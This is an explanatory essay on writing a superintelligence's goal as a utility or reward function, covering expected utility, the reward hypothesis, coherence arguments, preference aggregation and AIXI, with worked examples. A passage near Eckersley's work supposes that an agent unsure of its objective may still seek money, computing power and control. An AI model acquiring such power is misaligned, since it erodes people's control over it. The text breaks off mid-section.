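# Writing a superintelligence's objective as a mathematical function

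## What it means to write a goal as a function

An objective function is any function whose value an optimiser tries to make as large or as small as possible. For example, a delivery firm's routing software minimises miles driven, and a pension fund maximises expected return for a given level of risk. Writers on advanced AI use an objective function to describe what a superintelligent machine would be trying to bring about. Its standard form comes from decision theory (the study of rational choice). Writing it down early is useful because, as Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, researchers can study an agent that exists only as equations, and look for harmful behaviour in it, before engineers can build it.

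"Superintelligence" here has the informal meaning that *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives to "artificial general superintelligence". The report describes artificial general intelligence as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For example, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

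This definition is about capability. It contains no goal, so two systems could both meet it while working towards opposite ends.

### The general form

The standard formula is:

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(outcome | π) · U(outcome)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. An outcome is one complete way that things might turn out, and U, the utility function, gives each outcome a number, higher for better. π is a policy, a rule that determines which action the machine takes after each possible history of events. P(outcome | π) is the probability of an outcome if the machine follows that policy. Σ adds up, over all outcomes, each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The total is the policy's expected utility, roughly the average utility it would produce if the same situation were repeated many times. Argmax picks out the policy with the largest total, and π* stands for that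 policy. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, also judges policies by their expected utility.

Hibbard gives an example with a single decision, in which a police robot sees a gunman aim at a victim and must shoot or hold fire. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard gives these outcomes utilities from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt) and weights the victim's survival more heavily. The outcome is worth 0.8 if the victim is unhurt and the gunman dead, and 0.2 if the reverse happens. With his assumed probabilities, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. If the two people's places in the utility table are swapped and every probability stays the same, the expected utility of shooting falls to 0.341 and that of holding fire rises to 0.84, so the robot holds fire.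 Its decision changes because U has changed, even though its predictions about the world are the same.

The formula defines a best policy but gives no way to find it. Outside toy cases, there are too many policies to compare one by one, so any real machine would have to approximate. The machine's capability depends on how accurate its probabilities are and how close its policy comes to the maximum. Nothing in the formula ties U to either of these.

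### Two treatment plans

Most decisions come in sequences, with new information arriving between them. The terms for describing such sequences come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A small medical example with invented numbers can introduce them.

Suppose a machine manages a patient's infection for two weeks. Each week it takes an action *a*, which here means ordering a mild drug, a strong drug or rest. At the end of the week it receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation (a nurse's note on the patient's condition) and a reward *r* (the patient's rating of the week from 0 to 10). The sequence of actions and percepts is the history *h*. One possible history is mild drug, ("no better", 1), strong drug, ("recovering", 4).

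The environment, written ν, is whatever produces the percepts in response to the actions. The machine is uncertain whether it faces an environment where the infection is sensitive to the mild drug or one where it is resistant. The machine gives the sensitive case a weight *w* of 0.6 and the resistant case 0.4. Both environments here respond in a fixed way, but in general ν gives a probability for each possible next percept.

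There are two policies to choose from. "Mild first" starts with the mild drug, then continues it if the nurse notes that the patient has improved and switches to the strong drug if not. "Strong first" starts with the strong drug, which causes an unpleasant week but clears either kind of infection, followed by a week of rest. The return is the sum of the rewards.

| Policy | Infection | Week 1 reward | Week 2 reward | Return |
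| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild first | Sensitive (0.6) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Mild first | Resistant (0.4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strong first | Sensitive (0.6) | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Strong first | Resistant (0.4) | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Mild first has an expected return of 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 5 = 12.8. Strong first has a return of 14 whatever the infection, so it is the optimal policy, π*, even though mild first does better in the more likely case.

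The example also shows why the formula ranges over policies rather than lists of actions. Under mild first, the second drug ordered depends on what the nurse reports, so a fixed pair of drugs can't describe the policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) therefore defines a policy as a function that takes any history and returns the next action.

A policy's expected return in one environment is its value there, V. The last column of the table holds these values, and the machine's overall score for a policy is their weighted average:

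V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π in ν), summed over the environments

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) has the same layout, a table of total rewards for every pairing of policy and environment, with a probability for each environment and an argmax over the policies. The only real difference is that its table is larger, with a column for every computable environment.

Returns usually include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The table above uses γ = 1. At γ = 0.5 the two plans tie at 9, and for any smaller γ the mild-first plan has the higher return, because the good second week that the strong drug produces no longer makes up for the bad first one.

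The return is only one candidate for U. Hibbard observes that everything an agent knows about an outcome comes from its past actions and observations, so the most general choice is to treat whole histories as the outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replacing the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function on histories that must satisfy a continuity condition but need not depend on rewards.

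### Utility, cost and loss

Control engineers usually write an objective as a cost to minimise, while reinforcement learning researchers write it as a reward to maximise. The mathematics is the same except for the sign. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) compares the two conventions. If the cost of each step is the negative of its reward, a policy's expected total cost J(π) equals −V(π), where V(π) is its expected total reward, so a policy that minimises J also maximises V. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary for readers who cross between the fields, which defines the reward of a stage as the "(Opposite of) Cost of a stage".

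In the medical example, the expected returns of 12.8 for mild first and 14 for strong first become costs of −12.8 and −14, and strong first is still better because its cost is lower. A hospital would probably prefer to count how far each week falls short of a perfect 10, which gives expected costs of 7.2 for mild first and 6 for strong first. This adds 20 to both of the negative costs, so their order stays the same.

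Adding a constant to the reward of every *step* is safe here only because both plans last exactly two weeks. If the machine's choices affected how long a task ran, a reward of −1 per step would favor finishing quickly, while +1 per step would favor prolonging the task. Rewriting rewards as costs by changing their sign is harmless, but the practices that go with each convention need more care. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) note that planning methods usually count a physical resource such as time or energy and stop when they reach the goal, while reinforcement learning tends to assume an endless run of discounted, hand-tuned rewards. They derive conditions under which the two approaches agree, and others under which discounting leads a system to miss its goal.

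A loss function also gives a number to be made small, but this number measures a model's error on its training data. The training process lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what the model does. Take a language model in training to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of one). If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of 1/2, the usual loss is 1 bit; if it gave 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. Training lowers the average of these losses. The definition leaves open whether the finished model itself pursues low loss, some other goal, or none, so one cannot infer a trained system's U from its loss function alone.

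### Kolmogorov complexity and the weight 2^(−K)

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 might have come from hospital records. A machine meant to cope with any world has no such records to start from, so the theory of universal agents bases the weights on a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a very short program, "write 0 a million times", prints it. A string of a thousand coin tosses is far shorter but has a larger K, because there is almost certainly no program for it much shorter than one that spells out all thousand bits. The exact value of K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string.

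The complexity of an environment ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds to actions. The universal prior gives each environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit of program halves the weight, and an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. It is the conventional choice of weights for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formally defined agent that maximises expected reward over every computable environment. However, no program can compute K for every object, so the weights are well defined but no machine can calculate them exactly.

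### What the general form leaves open

Turning the general form into an actual objective requires four choices, and each can reverse the decision in the medical example.

- What U scores. The example scores the patient's ratings. A designer who mainly wanted to spare patients the strong drug might count weeks spent on it as the cost. Mild first then has an expected cost of 0.4 and strong first a cost of 1, and the machine starts with the mild drug. U might also score the nurse's notes, or the infection itself, which the machine never observes directly.

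- Which beliefs supply the probabilities. The two plans tie when the weight on a sensitive infection is 9/13, or about 0.69, and above that mild first wins. If the weights came from program lengths in a world with only these two possibilities, and the resistant case needed a program two bits longer than the sensitive one, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2 and the machine would choose mild first. With one extra bit it would stay with strong first.

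- What span of time counts. If only the first week matters, mild first wins by 5.2 to 4. Genewein and colleagues stress that for tasks with no fixed end there is no uniquely right trade-off between near and distant rewards, so somebody has to choose one.

- Who supplies U. The doctor, the patient and the hospital's accountant would each fill in the reward columns differently. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that safety may call for a utility function that users can specify for themselves. A designer could instead leave U partly unknown and have the machine infer it from what people say and do.

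## When a goal can be reduced to one number

The general form assumes that a single function U can rank every outcome and every gamble between outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when this assumption holds. They derived the values of U from an agent's preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem uses four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds a theory of reward starting from these axioms.

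- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

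An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of U.

A surgical example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an operation can end in full recovery, a permanent limp or death. Give full recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Continuity implies that the agent finds a guaranteed limp exactly as good as some gamble between full recovery and death. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of full recovery, the limp has a utility of 0.9. Now take an operation that leaves a limp half the time and kills the patient half the time. Independence lets the agent replace the limp with the equivalent gamble, so this operation is as good as a 0.45 chance of full recovery and death otherwise. The agent therefore prefers it to an operation with a 0.42 chance of full recovery and death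 otherwise.

The theorem determines U except for its scale and zero point, so the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged, which is why adding 20 to the costs of the two treatment plans made no difference. Other changes can reverse a preference. Squaring the utilities, for example, keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the utility of the limp to 0.81. The first operation then scores 0.405, and the agent switches to the second.

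The proof is secure, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sets it out in a form that a computer can check. But the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular machine satisfies the axioms.

U also need not be simple. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer who wants one particular policy can give the agent a reward of +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Even a machine that follows an arbitrary table of actions maximises a reward of this kind. So we can predict almost nothing about what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises *some* utility function, unless we also know what sort of thing U scores.

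### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a stronger claim, the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If he is right, designers can express any goal with numerical rewards like those in the treatment table.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) look for the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function U for histories, and the reward at each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. Computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses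 a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The axiom allows *t* to shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but not to change it in any other way:

U(t then A) − U(t then B) = γ(t) · (U(A) − U(B))

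The axiom uses gambles because preferences don't come with numbers attached. Let *t* be a day's wait in hospital. In the first gamble, heads means a day's wait and then full recovery, while tails means an immediate limp. In the second, heads means a day's wait and then a limp, while tails means immediate full recovery. If γ(t) = 1, the agent is indifferent between the two gambles when the coin is fair. An agent that wants the recovery sooner prefers the second gamble with a fair coin, and is indifferent only if the coin is biased towards heads by the right amount. For γ(t) = 0.5, the coin must land heads two-thirds of the time.

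The five axioms hold if and only if the utility of a history has the form

U(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · U(h)

Applying the formula to each step in turn gives a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount γ may vary from step to step. Much software uses one fixed discount, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to that case.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a condition that is easier to picture, which they call memorylessness. It requires that what has already happened never changes which of two futures the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, this condition is equivalent to their fifth, except that the fifth also sets an upper limit of 1 on γ. The Markov form of the reward hypothesis therefore fails for any goal in which the past affects what the agent should want next.

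### A task that no Markov reward can express

Such goals can be very simple. Suppose a machine gives a patient one injection each morning and one each evening, and the goal is to use each arm once a day so that neither gets too sore. The reward may depend on the time of day and the arm. Let m_L and m_R be the morning rewards for using the left and right arms, and let e_L and e_R be the evening rewards.

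| Morning | Evening | Return | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Right | m(L) + e(R) | Yes |
| Right | Left | m(R) + e(L) | Yes |
| Left | Left | m(L) + e(L) | No |
| Right | Right | m(R) + e(R) | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to m(L) + m(R) + e(L) + e(R), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable days therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable days, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both evening rewards by the same factor. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the result with an abstract version of this task with two states and two actions.

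The goal breaks the fifth axiom because the better arm in the evening depends on which one the machine used in the morning. This is easy to fix if the machine's description of the evening includes the arm it used that morning, because the designer can then reward it for using the other one. In general, though, the designer has to know which facts about the past matter.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often a goal has no suitable reward. For each setting of their experiment they drew 200 random goals, each consisting of a set of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some goals had no suitable reward, and such goals became more common as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Their algorithm quickly finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a model of the environment. They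 also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This poses a difficulty for the designers of a superintelligence, who can't list in advance the situations it will meet.

### Incomplete preferences and money pumps

All of this assumes the original four axioms. In the AI debate, critics have attacked completeness the most. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No U can represent this gap, because if the egg and the album had equal utilities, the person would prefer the egg with the dollar, and if the utilities differed, the person would already have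 preferred one of the two.

Many writers on AI safety have argued that a highly capable machine wouldn't have gaps like this, because they would make it lose things it values. Their usual argument is the money pump. Suppose the agent owns A and has gaps between A and B and between B and A⁻, which is A minus a dollar. It may swap A for B and then B for A⁻, leaving it a dollar poorer.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse to trade B for A⁻. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it never preferred A⁻ to B.

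Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that the simple pump doesn't force the agent to lose anything, and builds one that is meant to. The agent knows in advance that it will face up to four choices:

1. Take A⁻, or continue.
2. Take A minus two dollars, or continue.
3. Take B, or continue.
4. Take A, or take B minus a dollar.

The agent reasons backwards. At choice 4 it might take B minus a dollar, so at choice 3 it takes B, because continuing could leave it worse off and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. At choice 2 it might therefore either take A minus two dollars or continue and get B. Continuing at choice 1 risks ending up with A minus two dollars and offers nothing that the agent prefers to A⁻. So it takes A⁻ immediately, although it could have reached A for free.

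This argument needs the premise that only the options still ahead should affect a choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. An agent that follows Thornley's policy violates it. After refusing A⁻, the agent won't take A minus two dollars, and after refusing B, it won't take B minus a dollar. It can continue safely and end up with A or B. Gustafsson considers a refused option a sunk cost and argues that sticking to plans in this way has problems of its own.

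His argument is about what rationality requires, but the AI debate is about what machines will be like. An engineer can build a machine that remembers the options it has refused, whether or not a philosopher would call the result rational. So the money pump doesn't show that a superintelligence will have complete preferences. This also weakens the case for the other axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

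Thornley's policy depends on foresight. Suppose an agent refuses A, unexpectedly loses B, and must then choose between A⁻ and something even worse. The policy forbids both options. Thornley assumes the agent knows which trades are coming, and attributes any loss in other cases to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

Some critics reply that an agent with a single gap and a good memory barely differs from an expected-utility maximiser. That seems right, but an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest position that coherence arguments create a pressure towards pursuing goals consistently. That could be true even if no theorem requires completeness. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, gives a theorem for a world without chance, where the values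 concern only the state at one final time. Because the theorem doesn't involve chance, it can't do much to support the axioms about lotteries.

### Goals that resist trade-offs

An agent can also rank every option without having a single U. In an invented example, a hospital wants as many cures as possible, provided that the expected number of serious side effects is at most 5 per 100 patients.

| Plan | Cures per 100 | Side effects per 100 | Within the limit? |
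| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 8 | No |
| C | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 40 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 50 | 4 | Yes |

The hospital prefers A to B, but it prefers B mixed equally with C to A mixed equally with C, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem doesn't cover constrained goals.

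Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose an autonomous taxi always puts safety before punctuality. Continuity requires that some small chance of a crash exactly cancel out the benefit of arriving on time, but for this taxi any added chance of a crash, however small, outweighs that benefit. In 1953 Melvin Hausner showed that dropping continuity replaces the single number with a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for sequential decisions with priorities of this kind.

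A list of numbers can express more than a single number. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it, which would include the set of two acceptable injection schedules. But under a strict order of priority, punctuality would count only when two routes were exactly equally safe, and the taxi would never leave the garage if staying there were slightly safer than driving. Most people who say that safety comes first probably mean that it has a very large weight, and a single U can represent that.

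*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) narrows the independence axiom instead of dropping it. The paper deals with agents that receive a bonus for varying their own actions at random, a common technique in reinforcement learning. If the axiom covers all randomness, the bonus violates it. The paper applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment, which makes the bonus compatible with expected utility.

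### Adding up many people's utilities

A superintelligence that serves more than one person needs a U that combines theirs. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to do this. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms, that the machine's preferences do too, and that the machine is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

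U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here each w is the weight on a person, not an environment. If the machine also favors any option that someone prefers and nobody objects to, the weights can all be positive.

Harsanyi's conditions are stronger than they look. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 if things go well for them and 0 if they go badly. One coin toss makes things go well for both or badly for both. Another makes things go well for exactly one of them. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent, and the conditions require the machine to be indifferent too. Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the first toss, because it always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off. The conditions therefore rule out a machine that maximizes the expected product of the two utilities, since it would also prefer the first toss.

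The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ann wants a clinic and Ben wants a park, and each has a utility of 1 for the favored project and 0 for the other. With equal weights, the projects tie. But Ben's utilities are fixed only up to scale, so 10 and 0 describe his preferences just as well, and with those numbers the park wins by 10 to 1. Nothing in Ben's choices shows which scale is right. One could set everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0, but then a person who hardly cares about any of the options would count as much as someone whose life depends on them. Somebody has to decide how to compare people, because the axioms don't determine it.

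### When the population itself can change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people, but a powerful machine's decisions could affect how many people ever live. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that utility functions fail in such cases, drawing on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest of these theorems can be illustrated with four populations and invented welfare levels, where any level above 0 means a life worth living.

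- H: one million people at 100.
- H+: the same million at 101, plus 200 million others at 1.
- E2: 201 million people, all at 2.
- E3: 201 million people, all at 3.

H+ seems at least as good as H, because the original million gain and the extra lives are worth living. E2 seems at least as good as H+, because its welfare is equally distributed and greater in total. E3 is plainly better than E2. Yet many people think H is at least as good as E3, because they would not give up a flourishing population for a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. These judgments form a cycle, so no U can satisfy them all. If U is total welfare, it contradicts the last judgment, because the total is 603 million in E3 and 100 million in H. If U is average welfare, it contradicts the first, because the extra people lower the average from 100 to about 1.5.

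Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that every U conflicts with some strong intuition. Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the intuitions, but Eckersley replies that there is no consensus on which one, so building an answer into a machine would be irresponsible. He also doubts that learning U from human feedback would help, because the people giving the feedback would make the same circle of judgments.

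His remedy is to make the objective explicitly uncertain. One version lets the machine leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two links in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it by transitivity.

Leaving pairs unranked brings back the money pump. Suppose the machine can't rank H or H+ against E2 or E3. As it revises its plans, it could replace E3 with H and later replace H with E2, without ever choosing an option it considers worse than the one it gives up. Yet E2 is worse than E3 for all 201 million people. The machine would need something like Thornley's policy to prevent this. Eckersley says the greatest difficulty is knowing how the machine should act when it is uncertain. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option, but he considers none of these ideal.

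In the other version, the machine gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the links' probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1. With n links, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. For the four populations, the machine can at best give every link a 75% chance of being right.

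One decision rule is to always pick whichever of two populations is more likely to be better. A machine following it will prefer E3 to E2, E2 to H+, H+ to H, and H to E3, which is the original circle. It could instead average the utilities from the competing moral views. That removes the circle but produces a single U again, and the machine would have to put the different views on a common scale, as it did with Ann and Ben. Eckersley suggests a rule that avoids both problems. The machine takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin of probability, and otherwise asks for supervision. If all four populations were available and each had a 25% chance of being best, the machine would ask. The remedy is then only as good as the judgment of the supervisors, whose intuitions produced the circle.

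Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would disempower others only if those others probably threatened a wide range of objectives. But money, computing power and control are useful for almost any objective, so an agent that is unsure which objective is right may still have good reason to acquire them.

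## AIXI: maximising expected reward over every computable world

Even with an agreed utility function, a machine can't choose an action until something supplies the probabilities. Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, starts with every world that a computer program could simulate and lets experience eliminate the wrong ones. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes the simplest version of it in one line:

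aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each Σ, max or argmax give what it ranges over. The present step is k and the last step of the agent's life is m. Each percept e includes a reward r. T is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program (Hutter calls it U).

The line is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the sum over programs at the far right. Each program q is a complete hypothetical world that takes the actions a₁ to aₘ and prints the percepts they would lead to. The sum includes only programs whose output matches e₁ to eₘ, and the percepts before step k are the ones the agent has actually received. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that would have printed anything else at a past step.

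Each remaining program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The universal prior's weight 2^(−K(ν)) is shorthand for the sum of these weights, counting only the shortest program for each environment. Random worlds need no separate treatment because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The sum in square brackets is the total reward from the present step onwards along one possible future. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

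The other operations alternate between averaging and choosing. Σ(eₘ) averages over the percepts that could follow the last action, and max(aₘ) selects the last action with the highest average. The same two operations repeat for each earlier step, back to the present, where argmax gives the action to take now. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI uses an average in place of the reply because its world isn't an opponent. The order matters because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

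The weights of the remaining programs don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total would multiply every action's score by the same factor, so the same action would be chosen.

### A choice between two buttons

Suppose only two programs match the history and the agent has one step left, in which it can press a left or a right button. Program A is 3 bits long and program B is 5. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here. Their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 normalise to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the medical example, where the lengths also differed by two bits.

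| Action | Reward under A (0.8) | Reward under B (0.2) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

AIXI presses right, even though right probably pays nothing.

Now suppose the agent had already pressed right once and received a reward of 0. Program B would have given a reward of 1, so it doesn't match the history and drops out of the sum. Program A then has all the weight, so left is worth 0.2, right is worth 0, and AIXI presses left.

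Because AIXI considers every program, ruling out those that contradict its history never leaves just one. For example, a program that behaves like A for a thousand steps and like B afterwards fits the first thousand steps as well as A does. But it needs extra bits to specify when to switch, so it has less weight, and AIXI's predictions mostly follow the simpler program.

### Exploration and the limits of optimality

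Many reinforcement learning systems receive a bonus for trying new things. AIXI doesn't, and a small change to the button example shows why it explores anyway. Suppose left pays 0.3 under both programs, so pressing it reveals nothing about which one is true. With one step remaining, AIXI presses left because 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 expected from right. With two steps remaining, the totals are as follows.

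| Plan | Total under A (0.8) | Total under B (0.2) | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Left, right | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Right, left | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Right, right | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Right, then right again if it paid, otherwise left | 0.3 | 2 | 0.64 |

The best plan starts with right because what the agent learns will improve its second choice. No fixed list of actions does as well. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. By contrast, an agent with a novelty bonus might keep watching a screen of random noise.

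AIXI can also explore too little. Suppose B is 10 bits long instead of 5. Its probability falls to 1/129, and trying the right button raises expected reward only if the agent has at least 55 steps left. With 54 steps, AIXI presses left every time and collects 16.2, whereas an agent that always presses right collects 54 if B is the true program.

This is consistent with AIXI's optimality. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. The agent that always presses right does better under B but gets nothing under A, which has 128 times B's weight. Since AIXI is defined to maximise this average, the guarantee is only as meaningful as the prior, which depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

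Hutter also cites Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

The results on prediction are more substantial. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the total loss from this kind of predictor's errors. The bound holds however long the agent runs, and it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With weights of 2^(−K), the bound is proportional to K, so it doubles for a world that takes twice as many bits to describe. But the predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the actions the agent takes. For example, an AIXI that always presses the left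 of two buttons will learn to predict accurately what that button does, but its predictions about the right button may stay wrong for ever.

AIXI fails a stricter standard, which requires the agent to end up close to the best achievable value in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, which implies that, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, no deterministic agent can guarantee that its shortfall from the best value will stay within any margin smaller than 1/4.

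Agents that keep exploring can meet standards of this kind. But according to *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, agents that meet the strongest of these standards also die with certainty. An agent that has to try everything will eventually try something fatal. It can still meet the standard afterwards, because the standard compares it with the best policy available from the history it has reached, and after a fatal mistake every policy is equally bad.

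### Why no computer can run AIXI

A computer has to run the programs to find out which ones match the history. Some will run forever without printing the next percept, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. Hutter therefore describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a computer could keep revising its answer as more programs produced output, and the answer would eventually settle, but there would be no way to tell when it had. Meulemans and colleagues note that for an agent with an infinite future, this holds only for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best value.

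Planning would be infeasible even if the predictions required no computation. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, looking twenty steps ahead involves about a trillion branches.

Hutter's first response was AIXI*tl*, which considers only policies whose programs have at most *l* bits and take at most time *t* per step. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXI*tl* accepts only policies for which it finds a formal proof that they never overestimate, and follows the one with the highest estimate. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that this beats any other agent within the same limits, but the computation takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l* time. For programs of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10³⁰ times *t*.

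In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that runs in practice. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next percept from the most recent part of the history. A data-compression method called context-tree weighting averages over these models efficiently and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent randomly samples branches of the future instead of following them all, and samples promising branches more often, a technique that had recently succeeded in computer Go.

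Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. These are small problems, and the agent can't learn a rule that depends on something too far back in its history. Hutter lists long-term memory as a possible extension.

He also wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of 1980s arcade games in this way, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. By 2015 DeepMind's DQN had learned dozens of them, using a neural network that doesn't model its environment or plan ahead. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that this theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

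### Replacing planning with prediction

Since 2023, researchers have shown that a universal agent needs far less planning than the equation suggests. Catt and colleagues define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of working out the best ones. Alongside its weighted mixture of environments, it has a weighted mixture of policies, and it updates the weights on the policies by observing what it does. It then chooses

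a = argmax over a of Q(h, a)

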